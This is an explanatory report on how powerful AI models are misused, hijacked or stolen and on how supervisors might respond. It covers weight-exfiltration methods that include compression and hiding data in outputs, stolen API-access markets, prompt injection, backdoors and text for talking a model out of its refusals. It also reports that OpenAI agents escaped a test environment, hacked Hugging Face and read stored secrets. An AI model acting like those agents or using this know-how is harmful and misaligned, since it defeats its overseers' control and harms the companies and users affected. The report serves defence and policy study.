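# Misuse and hijacking of powerful AI models: how such incidents happen and what supervisors could do about them

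## What does it mean to misuse or hijack an AI model, and who supervises?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it thought too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model without permission the same day. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story on April 23.

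Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models can write text and software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, all of which are as useful to criminals as to anyone else. Misuse means that a person uses a model to cause harm, whether or not they had permission to use it. Hijacking means taking control of a model that is working for someone else. Supervision, a practice that comes from banking, is one way for a public authority to monitor the companies behind these models and intervene.

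Neither "misuse" nor "hijacking" neatly describes what the forum members did. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's unnamed source said they had avoided cybersecurity tasks, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. If the source was right, the group stole access to a dangerous model but did no hacking with it, though another group might have.

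### Where the model is, and who can reach it

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, developers feed the network huge numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The finished weights are a set of numbers that fits on ordinary storage. A thief who copies them avoids that expense and can then run the model and train it further for any purpose.

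Most customers of the big AI companies never have access to the model's weights. They use an API (application programming interface), or an app that relies on one, to send requests to a server that runs the model and returns an answer. Because every request passes through that server, its operator can keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls by publishing the weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines with nobody watching. Bengio and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall such a model after release.

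Several companies may be involved in a single chatbot. The developer trains the model, a host runs it on its servers, and a deployer builds the product, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. Sometimes one company does all three. When the work is split, the deployer knows the customers and the host handles the traffic, while the developer may know little about either.

An agent is a model that takes actions with tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language and leaves it to plan and carry out the steps. A stranger who hijacks a chatbot can make it write something false or nasty, but a stranger who hijacks an agent can make it send away its owner's files. This is possible because an agent often holds its owner's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who may use a system.

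Safeguards are all the measures that keep a model from helping people cause harm. Some are in the weights, because developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Others run on the server around the model, mainly filters that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. Others control accounts, including who gets one, how much they may use the model and when they are banned. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats data as a separate level of mitigation.

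No single safeguard is reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that in early 2026 users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps, so they recommend layering several safeguards. But the layers only hold when the model runs on a server that the developer or a responsible host controls. Someone who has the weights on their own machine can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can weaken its refusals with further training.

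### Five routes to harm

The most useful fact for anyone trying to limit the damage from an incident is whether the developer can still switch the model off.

| Route | What the attacker obtains | Can the developer still switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A complete copy of the model, to run and alter anywhere | No |
| Stolen access | Use of the model through someone else's account, credentials or server | Yes, if it runs on the developer's servers; otherwise only the host or owner can |
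| Copied capabilities | A new model with some of the original's abilities | It can block the accounts that did the copying, but not the new model |
| Hijacked model | Control of a model or agent that works for someone else, and of whatever it can reach | Usually, or the deployer can; damage already done remains |
| Harmful use by people with permitted access or a downloaded copy | The model's help with fraud, hacking or worse | Yes for an account, no for a download |

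The last column depends on whose computer is running the model. The only real defence against misuse of stolen weights is to prevent the theft. That defence doesn't exist for a downloaded copy, because the developer gave the weights away. Stolen access and abuse of an ordinary account are easier to contain because someone can cut the attacker off at any moment, so much depends on how quickly anyone notices. The forum group used Mythos from the day of the announcement until at least the day the press reported on the group's access.

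A model can be copied through distillation, in which one company trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights. It learns by imitating worked answers, usually a large number of them, though Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who managed it with as few as 1,000 examples. The copier doesn't have to train the student to refuse the requests that the teacher refuses.

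Hijackers can target a model while it is in use or during its training. In a prompt injection, they place instructions in material that an agent will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, introduced during training, that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Switching off a model with a backdoor is fairly easy, but someone must first discover the backdoor.

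Real cases tend to combine the routes. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec caught in summer 2026 with a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The tool searched for models that their owners had left open to the internet, and its operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a live model to carry them out. The model was to find new targets, break in, steal data and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The instructions also included text to talk a commercial model out of its refusals. In one operation, the attackers stole access, attacked the safeguards in the weights and put the model to harmful use.

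Symantec calls this "LLMjacking". Despite the name, it belongs under stolen access rather than hijacking, because the attacker mainly gets computing power at someone else's expense. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them from people or programs scouting for exposed models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files. This is good evidence that such scanning is common, but it is little evidence of how often it succeeds, because Symantec built the decoy to look unprotected.

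### Who attacks, and who meant harm

Lone users mostly want an answer that the model refuses to give. They may want it for a scam, blackmail or a fake intimate image of someone they know, or, in rare and much worse cases, for a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices with biological or chemical weapons. Criminal groups want money, and Markovic explains that stolen access suits them because the victim pays for the computing and the provider has no account in the thief's name to ban.

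Rival firms want a model's capabilities without paying for the research, and they can get some of them through distillation, which means querying the model and training their own on its answers. States may want the weights for military or intelligence use, or may only want to use a model for spying and sabotage. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Because these groups differ enormously in skill, the research organisation RAND grades the protection of weights on a scale from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the most capable states.

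An insider, such as an employee or contractor, may act for money, out of a grievance or on behalf of one of the other actors, and is already inside the outer defences. In the Mythos case, the group got in through two small leaks at different suppliers, only one of which involved the contractor. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed where the model was from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

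All these attackers are people who want something. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's models acted on their own when they broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026; CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues separate malfunctions from malicious use, a distinction worth keeping because a malfunction has no culprit to catch. Prompt injection is a borderline case, but it counts as misuse because the person who planted the instructions intends harm, even though the agent's owner and developer do not.

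### What a supervisor is

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision by two powers, access to information and discretion. A supervisor can read a company's internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview staff at any level and ask for more data, all outside the normal process of an investigation. It can then decide how to respond to what it learns, whether by giving informal advice, requiring a change of practice, delaying a product or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. Wills proposes a law that would forbid AI developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

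Banking history suggests that either power is weak without the other. *Clinical supervision* (Woods, 2026) recounts how Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England in the 1920s, thought that Barclays and Lloyds were running serious risks by buying overseas businesses. He could not make the banks sell, and refusing those businesses the Bank's facilities had little immediate effect. In the United States, by contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which has overseen national banks since 1863, could at first do little to a bank that broke the law except close it, so it sometimes let breaches pass. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) describes how Congress added intermediate powers, with cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and fines in 1978. An AI supervisor that could only shut a model down for everyone would probably hesitate in the same way.

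A legislature gives the supervisor its powers and writes rules in advance for everybody, while the supervisor decides what to do about a particular firm based on current facts from inside it. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, argue that supervision is as different from regulation as regulation is from legislation. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Reform* (2018) similarly distinguishes between making rules, enforcing them and supervising.

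Courts wait for someone to bring a case, and they also review what supervisors do, which matters when supervisors' powers are this broad. The police look for offences and offenders, whereas a supervisor may step in when nobody has broken a rule, because rule-makers may not have thought of the worrying practice. Woods, who headed the British bank supervisor, considers comparisons with the police, an inspector and a fire warden, and settles on a doctor, who diagnoses from tests and conversation but should not tell the patient which car to buy. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* states that limit more bluntly, saying that examiners do not run banks.

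A company's own safety team will nearly always know more than any outsider, and it may even have the authority to stop a launch. But its members work for the company that wants to launch, and the company's managers can overrule them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer, comes closer to being a supervisor, but while it has much of the information, it cannot order the developer to do anything.

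People object to supervisors' discretion. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve, holds that supervision "sits uncomfortably with the responsibilities of government in a democracy", since so much of it happens in confidence and outside published rules. Conti-Brown and Vanatta reply that discretion is what makes supervision distinct. Tarullo, who oversaw supervision at the Federal Reserve before Quarles, defends supervision but doubts that it works well enough. Supervisors fell badly short at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, and Tarullo expects more such supervisory failures even under officials who want tough supervision, partly because supervisors' superiors and the public can hardly tell whether supervisors are doing their job. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts enough of these criticisms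 to reserve supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation would work.

Comparing AI developers to banks can also hide a difference in what supervisors need to watch. According to Woods, banks are supervised closely because the deposits people use as money are debts of the bank, so the public has an interest in the bank's health. An AI developer can be solvent, well run and very profitable while a stranger uses its model to rob people. A supervisor concerned with misuse would have to focus less on the company's health and more on who can access its models and how quickly the company notices when the wrong people do.

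## Can a model's weights be stolen?

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a leading developer's weights. But attackers have accessed unfinished models at a hosting company and other secrets at leading developers, and most of the techniques needed to steal weights are old.

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a thief would want the weights more than anything else because they are the product of all the chips, data and research that went into training. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the layout of its network, which the thief may be able to work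 out from the weights. The thief can then run the model without its filters or logs, and can remove its refusals with some retraining.

Weights are also the part that a company has the best chance of protecting. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and hardly any of the staff and customers who use the model need to read them directly.

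### The ways in, and the five security levels

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack methods in nine categories.

Four of the categories are ordinary hacking. Attackers exploit software flaws to run their own code, or log in with credentials they have stolen, guessed or tricked out of someone. They may also break the access-control system or go around it, for example by finding a copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A fifth category covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as flaws in machine-learning software, and also includes distillation. The remaining four take more than work at a computer. Spies can tap lines or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. Intruders can enter the building, a category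 that extends to armed break-ins and military takeovers. Attackers can also go through a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems of some kind. Some of the methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts also estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the best-resourced states, if the target were an average technology company with only basic security. They judged that eight methods were probably beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of the strongest. The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers settled on an approximate "center of mass" of opinion instead of a true average. The experts largely agreed about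 weak attackers and ordinary hacking, and they agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They disagreed much more about strong attackers, physical break-ins and spying, which matter most for the higher security levels.

RAND then defined a security level to match each class of attacker, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The SL5 example in the table comes from *Security Architecture Overview*, part of a standard that the SL5 Task Force is writing for the top level.

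| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
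| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A development network with no connection to outside networks |

SL4 and SL5 differ more in how hard the attacker tries than in who the attacker is. SL4 should stop the routine operations of the best intelligence agencies, the kind they can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the rare target that a state wants more than almost anything else. The SL5 Task Force's *Threat Model* compares an operation against such a target to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

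RAND said its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so in 2024 an auditor had no standard to certify a company against. Several groups have since been working on this. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards institute, listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's SL5 document and a data-centre security framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

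### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. However, RAND counted one leading model, or arguably two, whose weights had permanently leaked by 2024, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The lack of known thefts is also not strong evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

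The closest incident to a weight theft since then was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, attackers used the company's internal credentials to access customer accounts. According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, Fireworks at first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. It corrected this a month later. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 林 adds that the attackers had accessed those models' weights. On October 24, an intruder also reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that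 investigators blamed the first attack on a well-known criminal group seeking money.

Claims Journal does not say whose models they were, so the case is not evidence that frontier weights were stolen. But any company that puts its weights on a host's servers relies on the security of the host and the host's suppliers. Fireworks also took about a month to tell customers that models were involved, which is worrying.

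In the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer, an employee took documents. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and then founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer. They described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Department of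 Justice does not mention model weights among the stolen secrets.

Ding was an employee with privileged access, so defences meant to keep outsiders off Google's network did not help. Two thousand pages also take up far less data than a terabyte of weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would hinder a weight thief would let the pages through.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to this kind of theft, though it concentrates on the know-how behind better algorithms. It lists 44 ways of stealing that know-how, many of which involve no hacking, since people can reveal a valuable idea in conversation. The paper notes that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival with the right ideas can save a great deal of money without stealing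 the weights. Its main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it, but this hinders researchers who make progress by talking to each other.

Leading developers have had other lapses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the companies' defences, lists a hacker's reported entry into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, Anthropic's accidental exposure of the source code of its Claude Code application in March 2026, and the Mythos Preview affair a month later. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of those secrets were credentials, which a weight thief would look for first, although having some of them would still leave the thief far from obtaining the weights.

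### A terabyte at a gigabyte a day

Someone who has gained access to a model's weights still has to copy them out of the company's servers. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the servers, copying the file out takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, and somebody may well notice in that time. If the thief could make the file 16 times smaller, it would take about 63 days.

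Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need a version that works straight away. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns, so they had to store little more than the pattern's number. They compressed the remaining errors the same way, then rebuilt the model and retrained it.

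In their main test, they compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of its original training data. It scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights with the same retraining scored 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, so the model's ability must have survived in the compressed file.

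Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. A bigger difference is that the trillion-weight model above starts at only eight bits per weight, so the same technique would make it seven or eight times smaller, and copying it would take 125 to 144 days instead of 63. To copy it in 63 days, the thief would have to compress it to half a bit per weight, and the small model's score fell to 48.4% at 0.58 bits.

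A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did worse. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. At three bits it scored 65.5%, but an existing compression method did just as well. Brown and colleagues suspect that the biggest models will be the easiest to compress, and suggest that one with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. For that model, however, they measured only how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, and did not test whether it could still answer questions. Their 16-fold figure therefore has decent support from one small model, but there is very little evidence for the 100-fold figure in their abstract.

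They also estimated how long a theft would take if the company inspected everything that left its servers. In their scenario the attacker has already broken into a server that runs the model, but each outgoing message has to look like a normal answer. The attacker therefore controls a large number of customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that those accounts receive:

days needed = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × fraction that can hide weights)

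If the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − *p*) raised to the number of days the theft takes.

Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights of two bytes each. The attacker has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can hide weights in a tenth of that data. This comes to about 0.6 gigabytes a day, so copying the full model would take 6,000 days, while copying a version compressed 32-fold would take 188. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of copying the model undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. If each account also receives one image a day, copying the compressed model takes less than four days.

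Much of this is based on guesses. If the chance of detection is 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the thief with the compressed model and text-only accounts succeeds about 15% of the time. The researchers chose 200,000 accounts because they think a thief using more would be easily noticed by the company. They also acknowledge leaving out two things that would help the company: a more active thief is easier to spot, and compressing the weights on the company's own servers uses computing power, which somebody might notice.

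However, the same figures suggest that a simple cap on total output would not be enough. The researchers assume 100 million daily users, who at ten pages each would receive about three terabytes of text a day. A gigabyte of stolen weights would be one part in 3,000 of that. No service of that size could limit its total output to a gigabyte a day, so the limits have to apply to particular machines and connections, and leave little room beyond what customers use.

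Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another defence keeps changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. An attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.

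They had the most success with a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records where a copy came from and when. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it. A watermark also doesn't prevent theft, and the owner can check for it only after getting hold of the stolen weights, so it is unlikely to expose an intelligence agency that keeps its copy to itself.

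### Protections and their price

The easiest protection is to let fewer people and machines near the weights. At SL2, RAND recommends keeping them only on a limited number of monitored servers, never on anyone's laptop. At SL3, people work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive actions. These limits slow researchers down somewhat and reduce their freedom, but they make other protections easier to maintain because there are fewer places to watch.

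Limits on outgoing data are stronger when hardware enforces them, since an intruder who controls a server may be able to change its software. RAND asks for hardware limits at SL4. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and voice. Text needs so little capacity that the limit on the language model's machines could be low enough to make stealing the weights slow. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that traffic-monitoring tools designed for ordinary companies may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. A company that suspects a break-in may also hesitate to isolate the affected machines, because idle chips are expensive.

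Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to work on unencrypted weights, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a sealed area that the server's administrator should not be able to read. RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 with the proviso "when available".

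Hardware to protect model weights is still unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do next, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts. It places confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations. Even perfect hardware would not stop someone who has permission to take the weights out.

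To prevent theft by insiders, companies need checks on their own staff. RAND introduces an insider-threat programme at SL3, with monitoring of what employees do with the weights and tests in which hired attackers play the insider. Higher security levels interfere far more with people's lives. For protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which they expect to change how a whole organisation works. They think protecting weights would be less disruptive, since a file is easier to secure than a conversation.

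### How far companies have got, and whether they can reach SL5 alone

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states. This is one commentator's judgement, not an audit. Anthropic gets credit for going further in places. Its February 2026 risk report describes an SL4 measure that allows only approved programs to run. The report also describes limits on outgoing data, but the network enforces them rather than the dedicated hardware that SL4 requires. OpenAI has published less detail. Its Preparedness Framework promises additional safeguards during development for models that reach a "Critical" level of capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will do so, but is vague about what these would be.

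The commentary's main concern is models that companies use only internally. Some have no safeguards, and others are research models deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief might prefer one of these to the product customers use, but the company may never have evaluated it and so may not have decided that it needs stronger protection.

An SL3 defence may also stop fewer attackers over time. In the IFP essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A criminal gang with a good hacking model might then do what only an intelligence agency could do when RAND drew up its levels.

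Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and many specialists doubt that a company could reach it without government help. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". They want governments to share classified intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and pay for protections that make no commercial sense for one firm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some measures at the top two security levels might be impossible without government involvement.

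The SL5 Task Force has not decided whether good commercial encryption equipment is enough for SL5, or whether SL5 requires equipment that the National Security Agency certifies for classified information, which a private company cannot simply order. Its *Open Questions* also include whether AI chips with the necessary security features will be available in time.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that SL5 facilities can be built "today with proven technologies". The design strictly separates the parts of the system, uses mathematical methods to check that they behave as intended, and includes data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction.

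But these are purpose-built facilities for running finished models. Developing a new model is much messier, because researchers keep changing the code and need to move huge amounts of data. The task force's draft would require them to use physical media for the largest data transfers between sites, and *Open Questions* concedes that this could severely limit, or even rule out, training a model across several locations. So the objection goes too far if it means that nobody could build an SL5 data centre with existing technology, but it is much more convincing when applied to a whole company that is still training models. No company could hold off a military takeover, which is also on RAND's list of attacks.

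Depending on the state is risky in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home, because a company that asked for help would be showing its defences to one of the more likely thieves. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government, but it warns that companies in such countries will find it significantly harder to protect their weights.

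## How do outsiders get access to restricted models?

Using a model without permission is much easier than stealing its weights, because a working login is enough. When a program calls a model through an API, it sends a request, the model's name and a key. The server looks up the key's account, checks whether that account may use the model and, if so, returns an answer. A valid key doesn't prove who is using it, so an outsider who gets into an approved account can do whatever the customer can.

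Sometimes a company gives outsiders access by accident. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, GPT-5.5 and other unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared for some Pro subscribers in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. An internal menu for choosing models had gone live by mistake.

### Two weeks with Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a plan to let a limited number of companies test it. According to an anonymous source, the members of the private forum, one of them an Anthropic contractor, were using it that same day, reportedly after guessing its online address. Because outsiders can guess an address, the server should also have checked whether each account had permission to use this particular model. Either it didn't check, or the group had an account that passed the check.

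Bloomberg reported on April 21 that the group had been using the model regularly for two weeks. It relied on documents its reporters had seen and on one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Anthropic's brief statement about a supplier's systems fits the source's account of how the group got access, but the claims that the access lasted two weeks and that the group meant no harm rest on the source. The source described people using the model, which does not require copying its weights.

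Value the Markets also quotes a security expert who told Fortune that if a random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China." The expert is guessing about China, but an intelligence agency could also use a route that hobbyists can find in a day, and it would not reveal its access by showing screenshots to a journalist.

### The trade in stolen keys

Other people steal access to sell it. The best-known legal case is Microsoft's against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and two months later it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' credentials leaked on public websites, used them to enter accounts with AI services, and got around the safeguards. It then sold the access along with instructions for making harmful material,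 including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides those involved into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who sold them, and users, who made the images. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on.

By 2026 it was common for one group to steal access and another to sell it. Greig reports that Google's incident responders found some groups that only break in and then hand over to resellers. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the resellers' services, called transfer stations. A customer sends a request to the station, which picks a real credential from its pool, forwards the request to the AI company and passes back the answer. Because the station keeps switching credentials, its requests look to the AI company like those of many ordinary customers. Some buyers are developers who want cheap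 access, and others may want to copy the model. Sysdig, another security company, found a marketplace called silver.inc selling hijacked access through Telegram and Discord.

*Inside the underground market for AI access*, a study by the login-security company Okta (Kirk, 2026), reports that the discounts can reach 70 to 90% off the normal subscription price. Thieves get the credentials by searching badly protected code and files, tricking employees into giving up passwords, or hiding malicious programs in software that developers download. Some of these programs steal session tokens, which keep a person logged in after they enter their password. A thief who copies a session token can skip the login page, including any second check such as a code sent to a phone. Okta examined stolen data that someone posted on Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries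 and included thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys.

Some cheap access comes from free credits rather than theft, and the company that gave away the credits pays for it. Kirk describes a service called Poison Claude that collected the $100 credits Amazon gives to new cloud customers and used them to resell Anthropic's models. A configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Other sellers run bots to open fake accounts. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 attempted sign-ups in a month from 251 internet addresses, an average of more than 400 per address.

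When credentials are stolen, their owner gets the bill. Kirk mentions a software architect who was billed $25,000. Google's responders saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a day, and of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. Unit 42 handled cases in which a transfer station was using an exposed credential within minutes, and found that victims are very unlikely to get their money back. Google, Okta and Unit 42 all sell security services and tend to hear about the worst cases, so the typical loss is probably much smaller.

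Besides leaving account owners with the bill, the Storm-2139 thefts harmed the celebrities shown in the images, who had no connection with the stolen accounts. Buyers of cheap access are also at risk, because the seller can read everything they send and may secretly give them a worse model than they paid for. And when someone commits a crime with a stolen account, the evidence leads investigators to the account's owner first.

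### What thieves find at a host

Companies that pay a host to run their models usually have to give it some of their data, and often keys to other systems. This made one such host, Fireworks AI, a valuable target for thieves who mainly wanted credentials. Breaches there in October 2026 exposed some customers' unfinished weights.

Fireworks discovered the first breach on October 6. *Fireworks AI Breach*, by the security engineer David (2026), compares what Fireworks and its customers have disclosed since. The intruder had read the settings of customers' model evaluation jobs, where some customers had stored keys and tokens. Investigators later found that the intruder had also reached billing records. Fireworks has linked this breach to a criminal group that sells stolen model access.

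In the second breach, on October 24, the intruder ran an unauthorised program on Fireworks' development machines. An anonymous source cited in a Bloomberg article, which Claims Journal carried, said that tens of thousands of files were involved, some with customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had taken prompts or answers from its live service.

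The documented damage came from the use of credentials, although the unfinished weights sound like the most serious loss. Uber had set up a cloud storage area for its AI vendor. On October 7 an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there without triggering Uber's alerts.

The coding company Cursor fared worse. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, it had given Fireworks a read-only key to a store of records from coding-agent sessions. An attacker got hold of the key and copied the records, a few of which still contained credentials that let the attacker into some of Cursor's business tools. The attacker found more credentials there, and on October 29 used one to plant a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the server that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to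 5,000 users may have received it.

Uber, Cursor and the productivity software company Notion all trace their losses to Fireworks. But David warns that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

News of a breach can be slow to reach customers. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the company first heard on November 2, almost four weeks after Fireworks had discovered the first breach. At that point the stolen data seemed to be only artificial test material. On November 6 Fireworks told Notion that customer data might be involved, and two days later Notion found transcripts of its customers' conversations with its AI assistant. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected.

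### Prompts stolen on the way to the model

A reseller sits between the customer and the model. OpenRouter, for example, offers a single API and forwards each request to one of many hosts. The customer may not know which host handled a request, or whether that host passed it on to somebody else.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos tested such services with bait. Between July and November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone used a key, the researchers knew which prompt they had read.

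At least three hosts had intruders, in one case since mid-July. None of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the thief copied every request the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying them as they arrived. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly took real customers' prompts too, since these went through the same systems.

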